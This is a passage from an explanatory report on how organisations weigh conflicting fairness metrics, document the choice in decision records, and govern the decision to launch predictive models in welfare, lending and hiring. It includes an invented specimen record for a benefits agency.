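Counting people also makes the conflict between the two models easier to discuss, because people can argue about how bad a wrong flag is for each group more easily than about whether predictive parity matters more than equalized odds. Both models miss the same people, but the second wrongly flags 50 fewer people in group A and 40 more in group B. The second model therefore does less harm unless a wrong flag is more than 1.25 times as bad for someone in group B as for someone in group A.

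To account for uncertainty, the organisation can repeat the count with error rates from each end of their confidence intervals. This gives separate losses for a small and a large gap, as in the decision table.

Correct decisions matter as well as errors. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, assign a value to each combination of decision and true outcome from the affected person's perspective. A medical treatment may help a patient who has the disease and harm one who doesn't, but comparing selection rates treats both as benefiting equally. The organisation needs its own set of values because its interests may differ from those of the people it decides about.

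*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) also starts from outcomes. Stakeholders say which outcomes they prefer, and software then searches for the decision policy that best meets those preferences. Lenders, for example, might want to lend to the people most likely to repay but also keep rates of lending similar across neighborhoods. Demographic parity then becomes one preference among several instead of a test the model must pass.

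### The existing process

The comparison should include what the organisation does now. *The Green Book 2026*, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, tells officials to compare business as usual, a low-cost minimum, a preferred option, and more and less ambitious versions of the preferred option. It also treats a pilot or phased rollout as an option to appraise. For a fraud model, a low-cost option might be to give staff a better checklist.

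Two rules in the guide would have been useful in Amsterdam. The first is that money already spent should not affect the next decision, so the cost of developing Smart Check was no reason to continue. The second is that social security payments are transfers. The payer loses what the recipient gains, so the payments don't in themselves make society better or worse off. An agency that counts lower benefit payments as a gain should therefore count the recipients' loss too, even if it has good reasons to stop payments to people who aren't entitled to them.

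Measuring how well people decide without a model is difficult. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain two problems in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on judges. Nobody knows whether detained defendants would have reoffended, and judges may detain someone for reasons other than risk, such as punishment. A 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and others partly solved the first problem by using cases that courts had assigned to judges at random. Because some judges release more people than others, the researchers could see what happened to the kinds of defendants whom stricter judges would have detained.

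That study estimated that following an algorithm's predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or detention by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities. But other researchers found that judges would have made more errors if they had followed all the cash bail recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that many US courts use. So an organisation can't assume that either people or models are generally better.

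Adding a better predictor also doesn't necessarily improve decisions. In the first randomised trial of such a tool in court, with 1,891 cases, decisions made with the tool followed its recommendations about 70% of the time. Their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of decisions made without it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) points out that this trial evaluated only one judge.

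Their own randomised trial of 4,681 cases had a better result. Teams of US child protection workers decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and could consult a model's risk score for a random set of families. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large, but these reductions were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

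Grimon and Mills could not test the model without human judgment, for legal and practical reasons, but they estimated that the model alone would have done worse than workers who had access to it. In the trial, the model seems to have helped workers concentrate on what had changed in a family. They did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores.

The two trials suggest that the restricted-use row of a decision table needs its own evidence. Measuring the accuracy of a model and of staff separately does not show how well they will work together. A small randomised pilot can measure this directly if the organisation also records what happens to people in the comparison group.

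### Eliminating options before weighing them

Decision-makers can rule out some options before discussing weights. Suppose a third model wrongly flagged 60 people in group A and 90 in group B, and missed 210 in group A and 85 in group B. It would be worse than the second model on all four counts, so no reasonable set of weights could make it the better choice.

This only works if the list of counts is complete. Wilms and Heitz show that, under some definitions of fairness, a rule may deliberately choose people who are less likely to succeed over people in the same group who are more likely to succeed, even when no other rule does better on both fairness and the decision-maker's goals. A lender using such a rule might refuse an applicant because they are too likely to repay. An organisation that finds this unacceptable has to add fairness within groups to its criteria.

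An option can also look good on past data but become worse once the model changes people's circumstances. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lending in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. A lending policy with no better alternative at launch may later turn out worse than a fairer policy would have, both in fairness and for the lender.

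If fairness is judged by the worst-off group, this can happen when approving disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point makes them less costly to the lender later than rejecting them would. If fairness means equality between groups, the lender may have to approve fewer people in the advantaged group, and its gains from the disadvantaged group must also exceed the resulting losses.

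These conclusions depend on assumptions about how loans affect credit scores, so they do not show that lenders usually recover the cost of fairness. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender who counts only prediction errors may seem to do better when applicants become less creditworthy, because refusing them then looks more accurate. The organisation should therefore estimate losses over several years and keep the lender's losses separate from the borrowers'.

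Setting limits that no benefit may override can rule out more options. Suppose an agency decides that no group's false positive rate may exceed 15%. This rules out the first model in the table above, which wrongly flags 20% of the people without the outcome in group A. It also rules out staff working alone, who wrongly flag 26%, even though they have the lowest loss when a miss counts as 3. If the existing process breaks the limit, the agency has to improve what its staff do, even if it decides not to deploy a model.

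People disagree about whether fairness constraints are moral rules or rough guides to good outcomes, a distinction drawn in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023). Someone who sees them as rough guides should relax a constraint that clearly does more harm than good. Someone who sees them as moral rules might keep it, but should still know who is worse off because of it, and by how much.

When a model could exceed a limit by accident, Panero and colleagues suggest using an asymmetric loss that rises much faster above the limit than below it. If each point over the limit is 19 times as bad as each point under it, the best target is the one calculated earlier, which keeps the model within the limit 95% of the time. The organisation can then compare models by their average loss.

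### Weighing the remaining options

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a method for comparing options that differ in several ways. The organisation scores each option on each criterion, for instance from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results, and repeats the calculation with other weights.

UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends swing weighting, which bases each criterion's weight on both its importance and how much the options differ on it. A common mistake is to consider only how important each criterion is in general. Even if most people would say that fairness matters more than speed, speed may deserve more weight when the gap between groups ranges only from two to three points while decisions take from a week to six months. If someone then adds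 an option with a gap of 20 points, the organisation has to set the weights again.

The limits come first so that a good total does not hide a terrible score on one criterion. The Green Book also allows for effects that nobody can sensibly put a price on. Officials should quantify these effects if they can and otherwise describe them in words.

### Objections to adding up harms

Some harms may have no common scale. Giving a child's injury a weight of 3 and a family's needless investigation a weight of 1 can seem absurd, or even offensive. However, an agency that investigates some reports and not others is already trading one harm against the other. Instead of choosing an exact weight, it can calculate the weight at which the decision would change, as in the table above, and ask whether a missed case is more than twice as bad as a wrong flag. People who think a harm should never be traded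 can express that as a limit, although every option, including doing nothing, may exceed it.

Whoever sets the weights may effectively decide the result. In Robertson and colleagues' law school example, the university chooses a different model after moving 30% of the total weight from demographic parity to individual fairness.

People's views of fairness differ widely. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) asked 43 people for judgments about COMPAS defendants and found that participants varied greatly in what they considered fair and in how far this conflicted with accuracy. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants chose counterfactual fairness most often, followed by definitions they had written themselves. Experts seem to use counterfactual fairness less often.

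An organisation can run the calculation with several people's weights. If the same option comes out best each time, their disagreement about the weights doesn't affect the decision. If different options come out best, someone with the authority to settle the disagreement must do so.

The person who lists the options may have as much influence as the people who weight them. With German credit data, *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) found that a lender could bring the inequality between groups close to zero without a substantial loss if it used separate rules for each group, but not if it used the same rule for everyone. If nobody had listed separate rules as an option, near-equality would have seemed to require a much larger loss than it did.

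Comparing totals can also obscure how losses are divided between groups. When a miss counts as 1, the second model with staff checks has the lowest total loss, 387. But group A bears 255 of that, compared with 250 under the second model alone. An organisation that puts the worst-off group first would therefore choose the second model without the checks. Wilms and Heitz describe two other approaches, giving extra weight to the losses of disadvantaged groups and requiring a minimum level of welfare for every group. None of these approaches helps people whom the organisation hasn't counted separately, such as the parents in Amsterdam.

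Finally, the probabilities may be little more than guesses. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) give uncertainty as one reason why judging actions by their outcomes doesn't necessarily give people a workable way to choose. Giving a range can be more honest than giving a single figure, but it may not settle the choice. If the agency in the decision table knew only that the chance of a large gap was between 20% and 57%, full deployment would be best at the lower end and restricted use at the upper end. The agency could rule out only the option of not deploying. Unless it can narrow the range, it has to decide how much extra harm it is willing to risk for the chance of a better result.

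## What should be written down before deployment?

Before deploying a model, an organisation should write a decision record that lists the fairness metrics it computed, the ones the model failed, the other options it considered and why it rejected them. The standard documents for AI systems contain parts of this record, but most describe a finished model or dataset and leave little room to explain the choice between options.

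### What the standard documents cover

| Document | Subject | Conflicting metrics | Uncertainty | Rejected options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A trained model | All error rates, which of them took priority, and why | Confidence intervals | No section |
| Datasheet | A dataset | No questions about model metrics | Known errors and missing data | No question |
| FactSheet | A complete AI service | Bias before and after any correction, and the effect on other metrics | Expected performance on new data, but no question about intervals | No question |
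| Impact assessment report | A proposed use of AI | Depends on the template | Usually little | Depends on the template |
| IEEE 7003 bias profile | Intended and harmful bias in a system | Nothing in IEEE's summary | Nothing in IEEE's summary | Nothing in IEEE's summary |
| AI Risk Report Card | One use of AI and one harm | No field | Separate fields for sampling and epistemic uncertainty | No field |

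Model cards deal with conflicting metrics most directly. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page document with nine sections, from intended use to caveats. They want developers to list the false positive, false negative and false discovery rates and the share of unflagged people who have the outcome, and to explain which rates they prioritised. They also want developers to justify the threshold and give results for each group and combination of groups, with confidence intervals where possible.

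The paper's own example card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, reports all four rates with 95% intervals. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups, and men as a whole have a higher false negative rate, but the card includes no judgment about which gap matters more. It also has no section for the reasoning behind a review of the model's benefits and risks, because Mitchell, Wu and colleagues intend a card to accompany a model after such a review has found that the benefits outweigh the risks.

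A datasheet describes a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues borrowed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Their questions cover labels, errors, missing information, the share of each subpopulation, and anything about the data that could lead to unfair treatment. The answers can show that the difference in base rates behind a conflict between metrics comes partly from bad labels, though they can't resolve the conflict. Most such documents rely on description, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) proposes adding numerical measures of bias in the data.

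FactSheets cover a whole service, which may combine several models. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) modelled them on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard. They acknowledge that some definitions of fairness "provably conflict", but do not ask the supplier which definition it chose over another. Their most useful questions are about how much bias there was before and after a correction, and how other performance metrics changed. In Amsterdam, an honest answer would have included the growing gap in false discovery rates.

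Their sample FactSheet, for an invented fingerprint service, shows how little a customer can learn from a completed form. The supplier tested for bias on its own employees and other office workers in the building, and observed no systematic differences. Elsewhere in the FactSheet, the supplier admits that the service works less well for people with a history of manual labor, who were probably rare in that building.

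Impact assessment reports start from a proposed use and its effects on people, but they have no common format. Some researchers have designed one-page summaries of these reports. People who helped design the summary in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) asked for plain language, a risk level with an explanation of how it was chosen, and a link to the full report. According to Wilson and colleagues, such cards usually give little guidance on describing risk, and even one that includes likelihood and severity has little about uncertainty.

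The bias profile is the central document in IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias that the engineering association IEEE (2025) published in January. Its purpose, according to IEEE's working group, is to use "productive bias" well and reduce harmful bias. An agency that deliberately set different thresholds for two groups could therefore describe this as intended bias. IEEE's summary also mentions criteria for choosing test data and limits on where a system may be used.

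The AI Risk Report Card, which Wilson and colleagues proposed in August 2026, has the most space for recording uncertainty. Its six fields are the activity, the harmful consequence, severity, sampling uncertainty (which they call stochastic), epistemic uncertainty and an overall risk level. Their example card, for the résumé-ranking experiment described earlier, has an overall rating of "very high risk".

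The example card gives the rate of harm as 54% to 57%. It omits the rate of about 21% that Wilson and colleagues found with a lower limit for harm, and mentions only that experts disagree about what counts as harm. The card also uses only one fairness metric, so a reader could not use it to find a conflict between metrics. Wilson and colleagues say nobody has tested how useful the card is.

### What a decision record should contain

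An organisation should write the record in two parts. It should complete the first before testing the model:

- **Purpose and target:** the decision the model will inform, the outcome it predicts, and how well the recorded outcome matches what the organisation wants to know.
- **Groups:** which groups it will compare, how many people are in each, and which groups it can't measure.
- **Metrics:** every metric it will compute, with a tolerance for each and a rule for passing.
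- **Error weights:** how bad each mistake is, for whom, and who decided this.

The second part follows the test:

- **Results:** every metric with its interval, including the ones the model failed.
- **Rejected options:** how each alternative performed, including the existing process.
- **Reasons and dissent:** why the organisation chose this option, and the objections of people who disagreed.
- **Approval:** the name of the person who accepted the risk.
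- **Conditions of use and review date:** what staff may and may not do with the model, when someone will look at it again, and which metrics they will monitor until then.

A document's layout affects what people are willing to write in it. When Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions that were grouped in one section. The researchers moved these questions to the relevant stages of the work, and reworded questions that invited a yes or no. A decision record should likewise ask about rejected options next to the test results, instead of in an ethics section at the end.

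Researchers disagree about how much of this documentation to automate. Arnold and colleagues expect most of a FactSheet to come automatically from the development process, since completing one by hand is laborious. Gebru and colleagues oppose automation because they want the author to stop and think. Each approach makes sense for part of a decision record. Software can copy metrics and intervals more reliably than a person can, but people have to supply the weights, reasons and objections.

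### A specimen

Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to choose which housing benefit claims staff should review for overpayments. The names and figures below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To choose existing claims for review. The model does not change or stop payments. |
| Target | An overpayment that a full review would find. Most are honest mistakes. |
| Groups | 2,000 disabled claimants, 400 with an overpayment (20%), and 6,000 other claimants, 600 with an overpayment (10%). Staff fully reviewed all 8,000 claims, which the agency drew at random. It has no reliable data on ethnicity. |
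| Passing rule | Pass if the whole 95% interval is within the tolerance, fail if the whole interval is outside it, and otherwise unresolved. |
| Error weights | A needless review counts as 1, or 1.5 for disabled claimants, who often need new medical evidence. A missed overpayment counts as 1. |
| Chosen option | Separate thresholds: 366 needless reviews (96 of disabled claimants) and 484 missed overpayments. Loss: 898. |
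| Rejected options | One threshold: 376 needless reviews (160 of disabled claimants) and 460 missed overpayments. Loss: 916. Staff choosing without a model: 500 needless reviews (180 of disabled claimants) and 500 missed overpayments. Loss: 1,090. |
| Reasons | A review is a burden, so false positive rates took priority. The chosen option also has the lowest loss. Legal advice on separate thresholds is attached. |
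| Dissent | The head of reviews objects that claimants with the same score get different treatment, and that 45% of flags on non-disabled claimants are wrong. The claimants' panel wanted clearer letters about the rules instead of more reviews. |
| Approved by | Ines Moreau, director of benefits, 14 September 2026. |
| Conditions of use | Payments continue during a review. Staff see the flag but not the score. Nobody may use the model on new claims. |
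| Review date | 15 March 2027, or sooner if either base rate moves by five points. Until then, staff also review 100 random unflagged claims a month, so that the agency can estimate all the error rates. |

The record's results table gives each gap in percentage points, with its 95% interval. A positive number means the rate is higher for disabled claimants.

| Metric | Tolerance | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
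|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (average gap at the same score) | 3 | 1.2 (0.4 to 2.0), pass | 1.2 (0.4 to 2.0), pass |
| False positive rate | 3 | 6.0 (4.4 to 7.6), fail | 1.0 (−0.3 to 2.3), pass |
| False negative rate | 5 | −10.0 (−16.2 to −3.8), unresolved | 6.0 (−0.3 to 12.3), unresolved |
| Positive predictive value | 5 | 1.9 (−4.6 to 8.3), unresolved | 12.1 (5.4 to 18.9), fail |
| Selection rate | 5 | 11.4 (9.5 to 13.3), fail | 4.5 (2.8 to 6.2), unresolved |

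A reader can see from this that the chosen option fails predictive parity, and that 8,000 claims were too few to settle whether it misses overpayments equally often in both groups. The reader can also work out that the single threshold would have the lower loss if a needless review of a disabled claimant had a weight below about 1.2, or a missed overpayment had a weight above 1.75. An agency that set the weight of 1.5 after seeing the results could have picked it to justify a choice it had already made, so the weights belong in the first part of the record.

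The panel's suggestion about letters is also worth recording, even though the agency didn't test it, so that someone can return to it if reviewers later find mostly honest mistakes.

### How complete are published documents?

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined all 461,181 model cards on the site in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, limitations, bias or a similar subject, down from 17% in October 2022. About 85% of the 2024 sections had no real content, usually because the developer had not filled in that part of the template. Only about 9,700 cards, or 2% of the total, had a section with real content, and many of these repeated text from other cards.

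Other counts give higher figures:

- *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) looked at about 98,000 models and found an entry for limitations in 17% and for safety risks in 10%.
- *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models, of which 18% reported information on bias.
- *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a discussion of bias and fairness in about 60% of 100 cards, though it was often superficial.

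These figures measure different things. A filled-in field may contain nothing useful, and a sample of 100 varied models does not represent the whole site.

All four sources are also limited because few models on Hugging Face are used to decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment. Many developers there share their work for free and have little reason to spend a day documenting it. A bank or public agency has more to lose and may document its models better, but these counts can't show whether it does.

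### What happens when publication is compulsory?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers in the city to publish a yearly independent bias audit of any automated tool they use in hiring. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a study by Groves and colleagues that found only 19 published audits in the first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an outsider can't tell whether a company with no published audit is breaking the law or has no tool to audit.

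The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the comptroller's summary (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). They called enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city has promised to adopt most of their recommendations (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

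The city's records of its own AI tools have a similar weakness because the city relies on agencies to report what they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

Better enforcement would produce more audits but not necessarily more informative ones. The law requires employers to publish selection-rate ratios, so an audit can comply without including error rates or predictive values. An applicant who read it could not tell from it that the metrics conflicted.

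### Do readers understand these documents?

There is less evidence about readers than about authors. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports interviews with experts, all of whom doubted that an analyst without machine learning training would understand a model card or know how to act on it. They all also said the standard card had too much text to skim. These are experts' guesses about other people, so they give a reason to test documents on real readers but don't show how well those readers would do.

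The people affected by a model may find such documents even less useful. *“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that model cards serve practitioners and regulators better than them. A rejected claimant would probably want to know how often the model is wrong about people like them and how to appeal, but might struggle to find either in a table of false discovery rates.

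An organisation could test a record like the specimen above by giving it to ten caseworkers and ten claimants, then asking them which group the model wrongly flags more often, which metric it fails and who approved it. If most of them can't answer, the record needs rewriting.

### Can a document make a bad choice look good?

People may trust a model more because it comes with a document, whatever the document contains. One developer who helped design the impact assessment card wanted a star rating so that buyers could quickly see how safe a system was. Arnold and colleagues expect FactSheets to help suppliers compete by winning customers' trust. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that model cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. A good card can also help people find a suitable model, so this finding does not prove that anyone was misled, but it gives developers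 a reason to write flattering cards. Amsterdam's public register still carried the city's favorable claims about Smart Check long after the city had abandoned the system.

Model cards offer little protection against this because their accuracy depends on the integrity of their writers, as Mitchell, Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They doubt that anyone could standardise the cards enough to prevent misleading ones, at least in the near term, and also recommend outside audits.

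If an organisation fixes part of the record before testing, people can check it afterwards. An auditor can compare the planned metrics with the published ones and ask about any that are missing. They can also see whether anyone loosened a tolerance, dropped a small group or changed a weight after seeing the results. Arnold and colleagues propose a useful rule for the part written after testing. A supplier may add test results to a FactSheet but never remove them, and must issue a new version whenever the service changes. Under that rule, Amsterdam would have had to add its pilot results below its earlier claims.

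A written plan only works if someone outside the project keeps a dated copy and somebody compares it with later versions. Even then, an agency could follow its plan exactly, publish every failed metric and still deploy a model it should have rejected. But a critic could point to the weight or reason they disagree with, which is much harder when an organisation publishes only its conclusion.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al.) warns that a datasheet may expose its owner to legal risk, and a candid list of failed fairness tests could increase that risk. Lawyers may therefore press for vague wording. One compromise is to keep the full record for auditors and publish a short summary, but the summary should include every failed metric, since those are the results an organisation would most like to leave out.

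## Who should decide, and what should stop a launch?

A senior person who answers for the consequences should decide whether to launch a model, after people who did not build it have repeated its tests. The organisation should agree beforehand which results would stop the launch, because a team that has spent a year on a model can usually find reasons to accept a bad result. Since fairness metrics conflict and few models would pass all of them, the organisation also has to choose which failures should stop a launch.

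### The steps in order

| Step | Who acts | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the purpose and ask whether to predict at all | The official or executive who runs the service, with people the model would affect | No recorded outcome fits the purpose, or a simpler change would work as well |
| 2. Fix metrics, groups and tolerances | The same person, with advice from developers, lawyers and affected people | Nobody can tell which group people belong to, or nobody with authority will set the error weights |
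| 3. Test | Developers | The model breaks a blocking limit |
| 4. Repeat the test | Someone outside the developers' chain of command | The results do not match, or the model breaks a limit on new cases |
| 5. Decide | The person from step 1, who signs the decision record | Another option, including the existing process, would do less harm |
| 6. Launch in stages | Staff who will use the model | The model breaks a limit in real use, or staff accept flags without checking them |
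| 7. Monitor | Risk staff | An alert pauses any expansion until someone has explained it |
| 8. Withdraw | Any one of several named people | Nobody may restart the model before repeating steps 3 to 5 |

The second step is the most disputed. Robertson and colleagues think it is unrealistic to set limits on several conflicting metrics in advance, because what a model can achieve depends heavily on the data. They would rather search for good models first and then let people choose among them.

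An organisation can divide its data so that developers explore the trade-offs on one part, the responsible person then sets the limits, and the test uses cases from the other part, whose results nobody has seen. Someone could still set a limit to suit a favorite model, but that model would have to meet it again on the new cases. A limit that protects people from serious harm should not change. If no model can meet it, that is a reason not to launch.

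### Which failures should block a launch?

The invented benefits agency in the specimen record set tolerances for five metrics, and both versions of its model failed at least one. If any failure had blocked the launch, staff would have kept choosing claims to review without a model. This would have led to 134 more needless reviews and 16 more missed overpayments than the chosen option.

At the second step, the organisation should name one or two metrics that block a launch if the model fails them. For a burden such as a fraud investigation, the natural choice is the gap in false positive rates, perhaps with a ceiling on the rate in any group. Failures on other metrics go to the person who decides, who has to accept each one in writing. An unresolved result on a blocking metric could justify a limited launch to collect the missing data, but not a full one.

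### Repeating the test and starting small

The independent tester should first rerun the developers' test on the same data. Any difference in the results points to a mistake or an uncontrolled random choice. Narla, for example, found that his fairness software gave different results in otherwise identical runs. He had set the random seed for the models, but not the separate seed the software used to choose randomly between thresholds.

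The tester should then use new cases. Some difference between the two results is normal. If each test measures a gap with a standard error of two points, the results will differ by no more than about 5.5 points 95% of the time (1.96 × √(2² + 2²)). A larger difference needs an explanation before anyone decides whether to launch.

A staged launch can begin with the model scoring cases while staff work as before, without seeing the scores. Staff then use the scores for a random share of cases, which leaves the rest as a comparison group. Each stage should last until enough people have passed through it to compare error rates between groups. Suppose an agency handles 200 cases a month, a quarter of them from a smaller group, and 80% of people in each group don't have the outcome the model predicts. Even if staff fully reviewed every case, the agency would need about a year to have an 80% chance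 of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 10% in the larger group and 15% in the smaller one. A three-month pilot would mostly reveal practical problems.

### What NIST and ISO leave to the organisation

The best-known general frameworks include most of these steps but set none of the limits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that follow it document the system's purpose, consult outsiders, involve assessors who were not front-line developers, make what Ragnedda and Ruiu call a "go-or-no-go decision", and assign responsibility for switching the system off.

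NIST says that analysis can reveal how large a trade-off is but cannot resolve it. How to resolve it depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should decide openly and be able to justify its decision. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI that outside auditors can certify an organisation against. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments, including when to do one, who is responsible and who approves the result. Neither standard sets a fairness metric or a tolerance, so one certified lender could refuse to launch a model with a selection-rate ratio of 0.67 while another recorded the same ratio and launched.

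### Three lines of defence

Banks have long used a system called the three lines of defence to decide who may block a launch. The business unit that uses a predictive model and the model's developers are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff set the rules and challenge the developers' work. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs and report to the board.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) proposes using this structure for fairness. The study tested credit models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within 12 months. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. The ratio compares approvals for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group with approvals for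 other applicants.

| Model | AUC | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple model that people can interpret | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |
| After reweighting | 1.1 points lower than before | 0.85 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a model alongside a second one that predicts each applicant's group from the first model's outputs, and penalises the first model whenever the second is right.

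Developers who compared only the first two models would report a choice between accuracy and fairness. Risk staff with a limit of 0.8 would reject both and ask what else the developers had tried. The debiased model is closer to parity than the logistic regression and more accurate. Before approving it, risk staff should still ask how often the newly approved borrowers would default, because the ratio doesn't measure whether they can afford the loans. Internal auditors would later check whether the rejection had kept both models from launching, and how often executives had overruled such rejections.

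The weakness of this arrangement is that the same bank pays everyone in it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have the standing to bring about change. A junior analyst may have the expertise and independence but not the standing to delay a product that a vice-president has promised.

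### What US bank guidance now asks for

Three federal agencies issued the guidance on 17 April 2026, replacing the framework that banks had used since 2011. It covers ordinary statistical and machine learning models, including those used for credit scoring, but not generative or agentic AI. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance gives fairness reviewers little to rely on. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so wrongly refusing an applicant counts as model risk only if it costs the bank money. The text never mentions fairness, and it doesn't name the three lines of defence, although it describes internal audit much as that framework does. The 2011 guidance put more weight on keeping validators separate from developers. The new text still warns about conflicts of interest between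 the two groups, but says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises it.

Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. An "urgent business need" can justify using it before validation, with limits or closer monitoring. For a model that decides who gets credit, a bank would be wise to define "urgent" in advance, because otherwise staff may treat any deadline as urgent.

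Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices and violations of law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reports that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The 1997 bulletin's appendix had covered compliance as well as financial soundness.

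Two later documents are for examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The framework suggests more independent validation where a failure would do more damage, but it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and sets no expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A US bank that wants a fairness result to be able to stop a launch therefore has to write that rule itself, within the limits of lending law.

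### How teams decide in practice

Interviews with practitioners suggest that many teams have no such rule. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people with experience across 23 countries. When asked who interprets fairness requirements, nine described technical or domain experts, seven described mixed teams that included testers, designers or clients, and four described managers or government authorities. Only one drew up fairness requirements by starting from metrics. Ten said their organisations kept no official record of these requirements, and one of them said everything happened in internal meetings.

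Teams also often put model performance, delivery dates and unfinished features ahead of fairness. In a team like this, an engineer may choose the metric by default, and a manager with a deadline may then cut the fairness work without deciding that the gap is acceptable. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers and researchers at seven large technology companies and found similar pressures. The interviewees had too little time for fairness work and lacked a common vocabulary with legal, data and fairness teams. The interviews date from 2022 and concern systems that recommend products or posts, so they are weaker evidence about banks and public agencies. The paper also cites earlier research suggesting that companies may avoid measuring fairness when no law requires it, because finding a problem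 could make them liable.

Missing group data gives teams another reason not to check for unfairness. In 2019, Holstein and colleagues surveyed 267 practitioners and found that they were already trying to audit models with limited demographic information. A team without such data can't calculate any group metric, and may instead claim that its model is fair because it doesn't use race. Alcarva's results show how misleading that claim can be. The lender's models excluded sensitive attributes, yet under the logistic regression, creditworthy applicants from the marginalised group were 16.5 percentage points less likely to be approved, a gap that only someone with the group data could have discovered.

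### Should affected people have a veto?

The choice of fairness metric determines who bears which mistakes, and technical skill doesn't qualify anyone to make that choice for others. France's banking and insurance supervisor, the ACPR (2026), says that disparities become discrimination only through a judgment about norms and context. It also notes that customer protection rules often require lenders to refuse unsuitable loans, while European AI law puts more emphasis on the risk of excluding people. The same refusal can look protective or unfair depending on which concern comes first.

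Affected people would probably choose different metrics than experts would. Participants in *I think this is fair* preferred counterfactual fairness and their own definitions. They also tended to combine metrics, and at least 20 used more than one. Experts more often choose demographic parity and other group metrics that are easy to calculate and familiar from legal compliance. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to have a say in a system's objectives before launch, instead of only reporting harm afterwards.

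There is little evidence from real panels. Amsterdam's client council persuaded the city to remove age from its model but not to stop the project. In 2019, two five-day citizens' juries in England considered a different trade-off, between how accurate an AI system is and how easy it is to explain. They preferred accuracy in medical cases, but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. Ordinary people with enough time can evidently weigh the same trade-off differently for different uses. But the juries considered hypothetical systems and had no power to block one, so their conclusions can't show whether a panel with a veto would produce fairer decisions.

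A veto also causes problems when a choice moves harm from one group to another. In the earlier two-group example, the second model wrongly flagged fewer people than the first in group A but more in group B. A panel from group A might veto the first model, and a panel from group B might veto the second. Staff would then work without a model, even though they wrongly flagged more people in each group than either model did. Panels may also leave out people with a stake in the result, such as victims of crimes that a better prediction could have prevented.

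The main argument for leaving the final choice to an elected official is that the official has to consider everyone and voters can remove them. However, welfare applicants and defendants are a small share of voters, and an official may care more about saving money or avoiding a scandal than about the model's error rates for these groups.

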